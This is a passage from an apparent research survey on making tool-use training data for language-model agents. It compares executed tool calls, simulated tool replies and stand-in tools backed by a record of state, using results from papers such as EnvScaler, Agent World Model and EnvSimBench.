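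The trained models almost never made an invalid call, yet they gave fewer than one in ten of the reference numbers. The measure is strict, since the numbers must appear in the same order as in the reference answer, but the gap is still large. The 9B model made hardly any invalid calls even before training, so it mainly learned to finish tasks, and to use about four calls per task instead of five or six. The experiment had no comparison group trained on the same tasks with invented results, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on running the tools.

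Ouajdi and colleagues compared their data with TOUCAN's. Qwen3.5-4B reached a tool-set F1 of 0.612 after training on their traces, a gain of 0.086, and 0.596 after training on TOUCAN's, a gain of 0.061. The share of tasks answered rose more with TOUCAN's data, by 23.0 percentage points against 19.5. Ouajdi and colleagues warn that the figures aren't "a controlled cross-pipeline comparison", because each model was tested only on the test for its own data set. Even a shared test could not have shown the effect of training on invented results, since both data sets contain only executed traces.

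### Slow, changeable and limited services

Researchers who build data sets by running tools accept many of the practical objections to doing so. Xu and colleagues describe real execution as "often slow and costly" and plan to train a model that simulates tool replies. Their traces also date from June 2025, so any search results in them reflect the web at that time.

The range of tools is narrower than the size of the collection suggests. Xu and colleagues started with about 2,800 MCP servers. They kept 871 that they could reach over the internet without a password or key from a third party, which excluded widely used services such as GitHub and Notion. Of the 871, 495 passed a trial run. For APIGen, Liu and colleagues kept 3,539 of the 16,464 interfaces that Qin and colleagues had collected for ToolLLM. Some of the rest had stopped working, while others had poor documentation or were too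 easy because they took no parameters.

These exclusions bias live traces further towards simple, open tools, which is one reason some developers build their own programs to run the calls against.

### Calls that run and are still wrong

A successful run proves only that the tool accepted the call. If a customer asks for 4 June and the agent books 5 June, the airline's system will still confirm the change.

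*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a training set. The user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without saying where, and the demonstration calls a mapping tool with the address San Francisco. A working service would return correct coordinates for San Francisco, so the call would pass any execution check. But a model that trains on it practises making up an argument when it should ask the user which location they mean.

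Such cases are common enough to matter. In the APIGen figures above, 6% to 34% of the pairs that ran successfully failed the last check, depending on the writer model. Some of the failed pairs answered only one part of a multi-part request.

Iskander and colleagues also estimated error rates in two of the early data sets. In ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues made by calling live services, an estimated 84.0% of the training examples contained at least one error in the request or the calls. In ToolAlpaca, which used invented tools and replies, the estimate was 44.8%. The comparison is uneven because ToolBench's requests are harder, with up to five calls each, and the documentation of real services is often unclear. The estimates also come from automatic checks with GPT-3.5, which matched human annotators' judgments on 86% of a small ToolBench sample and 76% of a ToolAlpaca sample. The checks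 did not cover the tool results, so the audit is no evidence that ToolAlpaca's replies were accurate. It does show that a data set of real calls to real services can still contain many bad examples.

Keeping only traces that end in success doesn't solve the problem either. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents for hallucinated tool calls, which rest on assumptions that don't match the environment. It found at least one in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task and 46.6% of those that failed. *TOUMAII* (2026), a data set derived from TOUCAN, comes with a similar caution that, even after filtering for quality, a call in a successful trace may be a mistake the agent corrected later. A model can learn from the correction, but under the usual loss mask it is also trained to write the mistake.

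### The missing comparison

The most direct test would be to produce two equal-sized sets of traces for the same tasks, one by running the tools and one by inventing the results, then train a model on each by SFT and compare the models on the same test. No published experiment of this kind has turned up. Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of traces, but the tasks in the two sets differed.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, come closest to testing whether running the calls helps, though they used RL instead of recorded demonstrations, and purpose-built programs instead of live services. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the same tasks and tools, either with database-backed programs running the calls or with GPT-5 simulating the replies. At every size, the models trained with running tools had higher overall scores on both BFCL and τ²-Bench.

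A further experiment in the same paper complicates this apparently clear advantage for execution. When the tools ran, a program could compare the database before and after each attempt, and the judge, a language model that decided the reward, saw this comparison. Wang and colleagues also trained models with running tools but showed the judge only the trace. The last column gives these models' scores, all in percent.

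| Test and model size | Before training | Simulated replies | Running tools | Running tools, judge sees only the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 51.9 |
| BFCL, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| BFCL, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| τ²-Bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 | 15.7 |
| τ²-Bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 26.4 |
| τ²-Bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 31.0 |

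Without the database comparison, running tools beat simulated replies in only two of the six rows. Most of the advantage seems to have come from judging more accurately which attempts had succeeded, and little from more accurate replies. The BFCL scores support this. For the 8B model, running tools raised the score on one group of single-turn questions to 80.4%, compared with 56.4% with the simulator. On multi-turn tasks, where consistent replies should matter most, the lead was only about three points. If the same holds for SFT, running tools helps developers more by showing which demonstrations to keep than by making the results in them realistic.

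## The case for stand-in tools that keep a record of state

The database comparison that helped Wang and colleagues' models so much needs a database, but not a real company's. This suggests a middle position between inventing tool results and calling live services. A training tool can be entirely fictional, as long as the facts are stored somewhere other than in a language model's memory of the conversation.

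A writer model draws each tool result from Q(o | h, a), where h is everything written so far. A stand-in tool consults a record, s, and each call a then does two things:

oₜ = reply(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

sₜ = update(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

In the flight example, the update call changes the date in s to 4 June, and a look-up twenty calls later reads that date from s. A writer model would have to find the change in a long text and apply it.

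Either a language model or a program can carry out these two steps. In the first case, the language model still writes every reply, but each reply has to agree with a structured record. In the second, a language model writes a program and fills a database once, and the program then answers all calls. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model in the second case as no longer the simulated world "but its author".

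### A simulator tied to a record

*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, a system PayPal researchers built because real customer conversations contain payment credentials and personal data. Each run starts from a scenario file that lists what the customer knows and wants, what the company's systems contain, and what should have changed by the end. When the agent calls a tool, a simulator writes the reply from the tool's description and the current record of state. Another language model, the state manager, then updates the record.

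The record may contain only facts that the scenario supplied or that a call with write permission created. Looking up a mistyped booking code should therefore return an error rather than details of an invented passenger.

But this rule is only an instruction in a prompt, so Khedar and colleagues go too far when they say that their design eliminates the main kind of invented result "by construction". They acknowledge that the state manager is "still an LLM, not a database" and may make mistakes when a call changes several records or has to undo part of a change.

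Khedar and colleagues' main evidence is a language-model judge's average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding tool-call hallucination across 49,331 conversations. The score measures only whether the agent invented calls, parameters or results. The judge saw the conversation and the intended final state, but not the record at each step, so it couldn't tell whether the simulator's replies matched the record. Khedar and colleagues haven't calibrated the judge against human ratings, and they report no results from training a model on the conversations.

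In *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a parser written in ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the call supplies every required parameter in the right type. A language model then looks for subtler problems, such as a start date after the end date or a booking that contradicts the task's metadata, a structured description of the current situation. If either check finds a problem, the agent receives an error message. Otherwise the simulator writes a result. It must use the metadata to determine, for example, whether the 4 June flight still has seats, but it can make up anything the metadata don't cover.

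Castellani and colleagues tested the simulator on 20 tools from ACEBench, a tool-use test whose tools are programs, so the correct reply to each call is known. The simulator matched the program on 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches involved details that matter little in a fictional service, such as whether a tool checks the login before the parameters. Still, if 6% of replies were wrong and the errors were independent, about 54% of ten-call traces would contain no errors. Ordinary traces may contain fewer errors, since many of the test calls were deliberately faulty.

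The project produced 85,447 tools. A language model judged the simulator's replies to eight to ten difficult calls for each tool, and Castellani and colleagues removed the tools with more than one mistake, leaving 73,883. They then trained three small Qwen3 models on traces made with these tools, and all three improved on all four tests. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 58.3% to 65.1% on ACEBench and from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank, another test of tool calls.

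Castellani and colleagues present the results as evidence of transfer to real APIs, but API-Bank, which they describe as realistic implementations of common APIs, is itself a set of stand-in tools.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a system that keeps a simpler record. It is used for RL, where the model attempts each task 16 times. If the same look-up returned a $35 fee in one attempt and $90 in another, the training could reward or penalise the agent for a difference it hadn't caused. SynthAgent therefore stores each call with its reply and includes the list in the simulator's prompt. When a new call means the same as a stored one, the simulator repeats the stored reply. The list has about 30 entries per task.

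A list of old replies is an incomplete record of state, however. Each entry contains the tool's name, its arguments and the reply, and a look-up of K7QX2M has the same name and arguments before and after the flight change. A simulator that strictly followed the list would return 3 June both times. It might find an update elsewhere in the list, but that update could belong to a different attempt, since the attempts share the list.

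SynthAgent still raised Qwen3-8B's average across the three parts of τ²-Bench from 18.8% to 43.3%. Most of the gain came from Lyu and colleagues removing important details from the requests and giving them to a simulated user, so that the agent had to ask for them. When they left the requests complete, the average was 28.7%, no better than the 28.8% from training only on mathematics and search problems. In a separate test, using a much larger simulator did not improve the results.

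None of these results for StateGen, SynthTools or SynthAgent includes a comparison with the same system without its record, so we can't tell from them how much the record contributes.

### A program and a database

Many business tools mainly read and write rows in a database. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system, AgentScaler, that treats function calls as database reads and writes. A language model can write a tool that works this way as a program.

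*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts with tasks from existing data sets, including ToolACE, and uses a language model to infer what software each task would need. The model plans the software's state, rules and tools, then writes them as a Python class, with variables for the state and functions for the tools. An airline booking system built this way would store the bookings and have one function to look them up and another to change them after checking the fare rules.

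Two language models then test the program over 100 rounds. One makes calls, including deliberately bad ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the tool's source code, the reply and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues discarded programs that passed fewer than 85% of the rounds, which left 191 with an average of 18.6 tools each.

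For each program, a language model next writes starting data, a task that can be done with that data, and several short functions that inspect the final state. In the flight example, one function would check that K7QX2M is now booked for 4 June. The reward in RL is the share of functions that return "true", so an agent gets the full reward for any sequence of calls that produces the right outcome. Each program cost about $1 to make, mostly for testing, and each task, with its data and checks, cost about 6 cents.

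Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model writes the tasks before the software. GPT-5 starts from a short description, such as "an online shopping platform", and writes ten tasks, then the database tables they need, sample rows, the tools and the code for checking the outcome. This order helps ensure that the data for each task exist. The pipeline runs each component and returns any error message to GPT-5, which can try again up to five times. The pipeline produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools, at about 57 cents per environment. Lee and colleagues paid less than 10 cents for each app they invented without working code, so a running program costs only roughly 50 cents more.

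*VULCAN* shows that a developer with only a tool's specification can also build a stand-in that keeps a record of state. Its pipeline turns specifications into deterministic programs, which return the same result for the same call in the same state. Agents then use these programs to produce training traces. The pipeline produced 78,000 examples from only 14 environments and 232 tools. Five models fine-tuned on these examples improved by 10.5% to 15.8% on average, depending on the evaluation setting. Crouse and colleagues, who also had only specifications, used a simulator for DiGiT-TC.

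Not every tool suits this approach. Song and colleagues say their method offers little support for open-ended tools such as web search. Castellani and colleagues argue more broadly that programs limit how complex invented tools can be, and they prefer a simulator partly for that reason. But one of their example tools calculates option prices with the Black–Scholes formula, which a few lines of code would do exactly and a language model could easily get wrong.

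### Scores on familiar tests and real servers

In Song and colleagues' tests, SFT on traces from a larger Qwen3 model raised Qwen3-8B's scores on all three benchmarks, and RL then raised them further. The scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 |
| τ-bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
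| ACEBench, agent tasks | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 |

The improvement doesn't seem to depend on how closely the training programs resemble those in the test. Song and colleagues ranked their programs by similarity to BFCL's and trained Qwen3-4B separately on the more similar half and the less similar half. Both gave nearly the same overall score.

Wang and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they tested the released EnvScaler models. The 8B model scored 45.0% on BFCL's multi-turn questions, against 43.9% for the untrained model. Its overall BFCL score fell from 53.8% to 36.8% because it did far worse on single-turn questions, which Song and colleagues had not tested. Wang and colleagues required the models to reach every tool through two general commands, one for listing tools and one for calling them, which may have disadvantaged models trained on ordinary calls. On τ²-Bench, the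 EnvScaler models beat Wang and colleagues' own models.

Most of these tests use stand-in tools themselves. Wang and colleagues also used MCP-Universe, where agents work with real MCP servers for maps, financial data, web browsing and search. They left out the 3D design tasks and those that need a GitHub or Notion login. Their published percentages correspond to the following numbers of completed tasks out of 179.

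| Qwen3 model | Before training | GPT-5 simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 11 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| 8B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| 14B | 15 | 19 | not released | 22 |

Training in running programs gave the best result at every model size, but even the best model failed almost nine tasks in ten. The 8B model completed eight more tasks than before training, the 14B model seven more, and the 4B model only one more.

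This test also gives a little more support to running tools than BFCL and τ²-Bench did. When the judge saw the trace but not the database comparison, the 8B model trained with running tools still completed 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained with the simulator. At 14B, both completed 19. The simulator had no separate database, so these results don't show how a simulator tied to a record of state would have performed.

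### Consistent worlds that are wrong

A program can contain bugs, which it repeats consistently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for bugs in a sample of programs from both projects. The models found at least one bug in most of the programs, but the bugs had very different effects.

| Measure | Judge | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a bug | GPT-5.1 | 74% | 88% |
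| Programs with a bug | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 83% |
| Tasks blocked | GPT-5.1 | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Tasks blocked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 46.8% |

The figures for EnvScaler come from a competing team. Song and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate their programs, and the average scores for correctness and robustness were above 8.5 out of 10. Both findings could be true, because a program can work well overall and still have one broken tool that many tasks need.

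In Wang and colleagues' programs, 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as a missing value, and another 14% from operations that broke the database's rules. Many of these bugs rarely matter in practice, and only about 4% of attempts during RL ended in an environment error. But when a bug blocks a task, RL can penalise an agent that acted correctly.

A missing rule may do more harm to demonstrations than a crash. Suppose the airline's update function never checks whether a fare allows changes. A forbidden change then succeeds, and a check that looks only for the new date accepts the trace. If the same model wrote the function and the check, it may have omitted the rule from both. A developer who notices the mistake can at least fix it once in the code and rerun the tasks.

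Generated checks can also be too strict or test the wrong place. When Wang and colleagues based training rewards only on the generated checking code, the 8B model completed 10 MCP-Universe tasks, two fewer than before training, and the 14B model stayed at 15. The better results in the MCP-Universe table required a language-model judge that used both the checks and the trace. But when GPT-5.1 judged each of the same 100 traces five times, its verdict on whether the task was complete varied for about 9% of them.

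Even a program without bugs can teach an agent the wrong expectations about real services. In Agent World Model's tasks, the user is already logged in and the agent never has reason to refuse. The 8B model's score on BFCL's hallucination questions, which test whether an agent avoids unsuitable tools, fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is a reward that always encouraged tool use. The other two models' scores hardly changed.

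EnvScaler's training data had a different gap. It included no tasks in which a necessary tool was missing. On the BFCL questions that test this situation, Qwen3-8B scored 33.5% before SFT and 33.0% after, although its overall multi-turn score rose by eight points.

The invented services are also small and unusually dependable. An Agent World Model database has 129 records on average, so a flight search in one wouldn't return thousands of results. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their programs don't explicitly simulate delays, network problems or the error patterns of real systems, and that a language model's version of a company's rules may differ from the real ones. A record of state prevents contradictions within the invented world, but it can't correct these differences from real services.

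### What model developers report doing

Companies that train large models often combine these methods. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a collection of more than 3,000 real MCP tools and 20,000 invented ones. A simulator answers the agent's tool calls and "maintains and updates state after each tool execution". It also varies the outcomes to include partial failures and unusual cases. The report doesn't explain whether a database or a language model keeps the state. A language-model judge compares each trace with the task's success criteria, and only successful traces go into training.

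Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that simulations don't fully match real environments, so they run real code for programming tasks, where they can use a test suite to check whether the agent succeeded. This division makes sense because running code in an isolated environment is relatively easy and doesn't put anyone's bookings or money at risk.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has relied more on generated programs. According to Wang and colleagues, it trained its V3.2 model on thousands of executable environments but released neither the environments nor the pipeline that made them. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) combines real code execution with both kinds of stand-in tool, some run by fixed rules and others by language models.

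Reports from 2026 show the same variety. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes two pipelines that simulate agents using tools, built for Solar Open, a model from the Korean company Upstage. It reports that training on simulated data alone, without dedicated RL, gave the model a score of 60 on τ²-Bench. *Agent-World* (2026) describes agents that train in synthesised environments after SFT on 40,000 traces from an in-house version of Doubao-Seed-1.8.

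*K2-Horizon* (2026), one of the newest reports, comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and is unrelated to Kimi K2. The developers used RL to train five versions of their largest model, each for a different area, including one for tool use, and then merged them. Each version was trained in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome.

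We can't tell from these reports which method works better, because each describes a finished model whose developers changed many things at once. Outside researchers also have little to test. Lyu and colleagues complain that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other leading models rely mainly on synthetic data for agent training but release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it. The K2-Horizon team is much more open and says it has released every pipeline behind its data, but its list of code repositories includes none for the section on tool use.

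## How accurately language models imitate tools

Even when the facts in a demonstration are invented, valid tool calls should succeed, invalid ones should fail, and changes should persist. Researchers can test this by giving a language model a tool call and comparing its reply with the output from running the tool's code.

### Four hundred calls with known outcomes

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 single tool calls from 167 environments. The environments are programs generated for EnvScaler, so running a program gives the correct outcome of each call. An agent first used each program for up to 30 steps while software recorded every call, its reply, and the stored data before and after. Liu and colleagues then chose 20 calls that failed, 80 that succeeded without changing anything, and 300 that changed between one and twelve stored values.

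For each call, a model received the current state, the call and the tool's code. It had to write the reply and list the changes to the state. Two measures score the answer:

reply match: 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

state match: 1 if Δ̂ = Δ, otherwise 0

Here o is the true reply, Δ is the true set of changes, and a hat marks the model's predictions. Both measures are all-or-nothing. If moving a booking to 4 June also adds a $35 charge to the customer's account, a model that predicts the new date but omits the charge gets no credit for the state.

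The scores, in percent, were as follows. Reasoning was off except in the last column.

| Model | Reply match, state changes | State match, nothing changes | State match, state changes | State match, state changes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7 | 100 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 100 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 100 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7 | 100 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
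| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3 | 100 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 | 99 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 99 | 17.3 | 19.7 |

A model that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on calls that change nothing, so the models' near-perfect scores on those calls are less impressive than they look. When a call did change something, the models got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time.

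Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes rose. The models got the state right in 36% to 72% of cases with one change, 8% to 28% with two, and 0% to 4% with exactly five. Across all calls with five or more changes, accuracy was about 3% to 12%. It recovered somewhat at seven changes, where many calls make the same change repeatedly. For example, blocking ten days in a rental calendar makes ten changes, but the model only has to list the dates. The models had much more trouble with calls that make several different changes in different places. The pattern was similar in a larger set of 1,300 calls, with 100 at each number of changes.

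The averages also depend on which calls Liu and colleagues chose. Of the 300 state-changing calls, 250 make three or more changes. In a training set they built to mirror the source environments, almost half of the state-changing calls make only one or two. With the training set's mix, GPT-5.4's state match would be about 29% instead of 22.7%, which is still low.

### Correct replies that hide a wrong state

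The most important error occurs when a model reproduces the tool's reply exactly but predicts the wrong state. One call in the test checks a one-time password and should change five values. Six of the seven models wrote the correct reply, but none got the state right, and three of the six left the "verified" flag unchanged. An agent would see nothing wrong in the reply, but a later look-up could show that the verification had never happened.

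Liu and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share of state errors that come with a correct reply. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they report 50% to 64% in the main text for calls with three or more changes. In the appendix, they report 60% to 100% at every number of changes, but the detailed figures there go as low as 23%. Combining those detailed figures for three to six changes gives 61% for Gemini, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek and 79% for GLM-5. All of these overall shares are at least 50%.

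The share was much lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, whose replies rarely matched the expected format. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be safer simulators, since a mismatched reply can warn developers. But detecting a mismatch requires a true reply for comparison, which a developer writing traces offline doesn't have. Claude's replies also often failed to match when its state was right, so a mismatch would be a poor warning anyway.

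How much a hidden error matters depends on what the agent does next. If a booking is stored with the wrong date and the agent looks it up again, the error appears in the trace and the demonstration contains a contradiction. A wrong entry in a log that the agent never opens doesn't appear in the trace.

### Five calls in a row

Errors add up over a trace, as the estimate for SynthTools showed. If they are independent and each reply is right with probability p, all n replies are right with probability pⁿ. GPT-5.4 matched the reply on 75.7% of state-changing calls, so for five such calls the probability is

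0.757⁵ ≈ 0.25

or about one trace in four. With GLM-5's 81.7%, it is about 36%.

Independence is only a rough assumption. A model that misunderstands a tool will probably misunderstand it each time, which concentrates the errors in fewer traces and leaves more traces without any. But every call in the test started from the correct state, whereas in a trace one mistake can cause others. Without the assumption, 75.7% accuracy per call could mean that anywhere from none to 75.7% of traces are free of errors. The calculation also counts harmless differences in wording as errors, so it may understate the share of usable traces.

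### Where the test is too strict, and where it is too easy

Exact matching penalises models for trivial differences. When a tool returned a structured record with a "success" field and the error message "Security not found", Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned only the message and scored zero for the reply. Turning on reasoning raised Claude's reply match on state-changing calls from 12.0% to 60.7% but its state match by only about two points, so its low reply score without reasoning had little to do with understanding what the tools do.

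Some values, such as timestamps, are also impossible to predict because they exist only once the code runs. In the password example, Qwen3.5 got four of the five changes right and missed the time of verification by 34 seconds. On calls with three or more changes, 23% to 28% of the state errors included such values. If GPT-5.4 got full credit for all of those cases, including any with other mistakes, its state match on these calls would rise from 19% to about 42%, and most of its errors would remain.

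The main results come from runs without reasoning. In supplementary runs with reasoning, DeepSeek's state match on state-changing calls almost doubled, but no other model gained more than 2.4 points.

In other ways, the test was easier than writing a trace, because the models had the tool's code and its complete current state, and a writer model usually has neither. Even so, they sometimes invented rules. In one call, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings, which the program accepted. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, but they were more than eleven days apart. GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. In another call, DeepSeek refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although its prompt listed the task as in progress.

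Liu and colleagues think that in the last case the model's general knowledge of such software overrode the information in front of it. A writer model without the code has to rely on that general knowledge. For a fictional tool, it could reasonably invent a rule against duplicate sightings, but it would break its own rule by treating sightings eleven days apart as duplicates.

Training can improve a simulator to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 6,230 examples from environments outside the test. Its state match over all 400 calls was 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning. It got 80% of calls right when they made one change to the state, but only 2% when they made five.

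### More forgiving comparisons

Alibaba's Qwen team used a less rigid comparison in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They recorded agents working with real software, then had language models predict the software's reply to each action from the earlier steps and the action itself. A judge model compared each prediction with the real reply and accepted any plausible timestamp or identifier. Models that supported reasoning used it.

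GPT-5.4 scored highest at imitating replies from MCP tools, with 70.1 out of 100. The score is an average rating of five qualities, including format, factual accuracy and consistency, not the percentage of replies that were right. No model scored above 37.8 on web searches, which is unsurprising because the contents of the web keep changing. Models scored lowest on factual accuracy and highest on format and consistency. This is fairly encouraging for writing demonstrations without running the tools, because supporters of that approach care more about how a tool behaves than about whether its facts are real.

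The team also wrote automatic checks for whether a reply reflected an earlier change, such as an edit to a file the agent later reads. GPT-5.4 passed 88% of these checks with MCP tools and 54% at the command line. The MCP result looks much better than the state scores in EnvSimBench, but the tasks differ. A later reply may depend on only one or two earlier changes, so a model can get it right without knowing the complete state.

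Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, applied the same kind of judging to three EnvScaler programs, for diet planning, shopping and employee benefits. GPT-5.6, a newer model than those Liu and colleagues tested, scored 77 to 89 with only the usual instructions and the earlier steps. Long and colleagues then used 3 to 16 recorded traces for each program to write a guide to how its tools behave. With this guide and an explicit record of state, the model scored 85 to 98. A few recorded traces can apparently help a good deal with ordinary business tools.

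Simulated tool results can be imperfect but still good enough for some purposes, such as judging whether an agent completed its task. In *Gecko*, a judge recognised 91.3% of successful attempts from simulated results and 96.7% from real ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures with either kind.

### Forgetting changes and remembering false ones

A simulator can lose earlier changes through state drift. It can also treat a change that never happened as real and carry it forward without error. Long and colleagues found that this second error can ruin almost every trace.

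Long and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent working directly with the game completed 93% of the tasks. When a language model with ordinary instructions simulated the game, the agent appeared to complete 97%, but only 3% of the tasks succeeded when the researchers replayed its actions in the actual game.

In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The simulator replied that a box of tissues was now in its new place, but in the actual game the agent was still carrying it. The simulator's later replies were consistent with its mistake, so checking the simulated trace for contradictions would not have revealed it. Most chores in ALFWorld involve putting something somewhere, so this one error may explain much of the gap. Because the same error can recur across traces, errors in different traces are not independent.

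The gap was smaller in SciWorld, a game about science experiments, where the agent appeared to complete 92.5% of the tasks in the simulation and 45% succeeded on replay. Adding the guide drawn from earlier traces and an explicit record of state raised replay success to 85% in ALFWorld and 60% in SciWorld. Long and colleagues added both at once, so their replay results don't separate the effect of the record from that of the guide.

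Training the simulator may also work. In *From Word to World* (2025), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 simulated ALFWorld, and agents' actions from the simulation then succeeded in the actual game at 96% of the normal rate, compared with 91% for SciWorld. The simulator drifted more in open-ended settings, where possible replies vary widely, but occasionally giving it real results reduced the drift.

A simulator that reads from a record can also be quite consistent. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a system similar to StateGen, in which one language model keeps the record and another writes the replies. The rate of invented tool content was 1.33%, rising to 3.61% when a weaker model, GPT-4o, kept the record. Human reviewers checked 50 changes to the record and judged 92% of them correct. This is far above the state scores in EnvSimBench, but it probably doesn't indicate a much better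 simulator, because the reviewers checked changes within an invented scenario, while Liu and colleagues required every value to match the output of a program. A low rate of invented content is therefore good evidence that a simulator keeps to its scenario, but little evidence that a real service would respond the same way.

### A comparison with a real workplace app

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how accurately simulated tools imitate a commercial service. They took 50 recorded calls to 14 tools in Lark, an app for workplace chat and calendars. Half of the calls had succeeded and half had failed. For each call, they reconstructed the state Lark had been in, so that a simulated tool couldn't fail just because a user or calendar was missing. They then compared the results from two kinds of simulated tool with the real outcomes.

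In 29 of the 50 cases (58%), a simulation that relied only on the documentation agreed with Lark about whether the call succeeded. Guessing at random would give about 50%. The simulation wrongly rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and wrongly accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The wrong rejections matter more for ordinary demonstrations, because most calls by a competent agent are valid. With only 50 calls, the margin of error is about 14 points, but even the top of that range, about 72%, would be poor.

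For the other kind, Wang and colleagues first recorded how Lark behaves. Human annotators wrote valid calls for each tool, and a language model altered them to produce invalid ones, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory options. The researchers ran all the calls on the real service with test accounts. A language model then used the recorded replies to write a Python program for each tool.

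These programs' decisions to accept or reject a call matched Lark's in 47 of the 50 cases (94%). In the other three, they rejected two valid calls and accepted one invalid call. Their replies were also much closer to Lark's in wording and structure, scoring 0.87 on METEOR, a measure of text similarity that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for the simulation based on documentation.

The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using code from that of having real examples. Wang and colleagues point out that documentation often leaves out hidden restrictions and how a service handles errors, so the examples probably matter a lot. Collecting them requires access to the service, though only once. A developer with only the documentation can't collect them or find out which valid calls a simulator wrongly rejects.

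## What checks after generation can catch

Developers who can't run a tool can still repair or delete bad traces after a model has written them. How much this helps depends on what they can compare each trace with. Most automatic checks compare one part of a trace with another, or with the tool's documentation, so they can find contradictions but miss false results that are consistent with the rest of the trace and the documentation.

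### Six checks on one flight change

Suppose a writer model writes an entire trace in which the agent moves booking K7QX2M to 4 June. The airline actually forbids changes to this fare, but neither the tool's documentation nor the agent's instructions mentions the rule. The table lists six checks and, for each one, a mistake it would catch in a trace like this.

| Check | What it compares the trace with | A mistake it would catch |
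|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The input format in the tool's documentation | The update call has no date |
| Tool names | The list of available tools | The agent calls a tool named swap_flight, which isn't on the list |
| Source of each argument | Earlier text in the trace | The agent asks for flight 481 after the look-up returned 418 |
| Agreement between results | Other results in the trace | A later look-up still shows 3 June |
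| A language model's verdict | The request, the instructions and the whole trace | The agent skips a confirmation that its instructions require |
| Known truth | The airline's own system, or a record of its rules | The airline doesn't allow the change |

The forbidden change passes the first five checks. Both calls are well formed and use listed tools, every argument comes from the customer or the look-up, and the confirmation shows the date the agent requested. A language model judging the trace may have learned in training that many cheap fares can't be changed, but it can't look up the rule for this fare, so it would probably approve the trace.

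For a fictional airline, a developer would first have to write the rules in a program or a scenario file, which is already part of a stand-in tool.

Simple checks are still worth running because a language model's verdict doesn't replace them. In *ToolLoop* (2026), which describes a pipeline for tool-use data, the language model judge agreed with human annotators on 94 of 100 examples. Some of the disagreements involved calls that used a fraction where the tool required an integer, an error that a few lines of code would always catch. Others involved mistakes of meaning, such as treating the name of another kind of place as a city, which code alone has trouble catching. Simia's rule-based repair, for example, handles only syntax and tool names.

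Simple faults are also common in traces that reach correct answers. *VGR-Searcher* (2026), on agents that search the web with images, checked 3,609 such traces for malformed arguments, empty searches, references to missing images and unsupported web addresses. Deleting every flagged trace would have removed up to 40.1% of them. The paper instead moved the check into the collection process, where it could intercept a bad call before the agent went on, and the share of flagged traces fell to 9.8%. Developers can't do this when a model writes the whole trace in one pass.

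### Turning ordinary text into traces

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, rely on checks after generation more heavily than most, because their pipeline, GEM, starts with web text rather than tools or traces. In a sample of about 250,000 passages, roughly 14% described a procedure with several steps, such as filing a hospital reimbursement claim.

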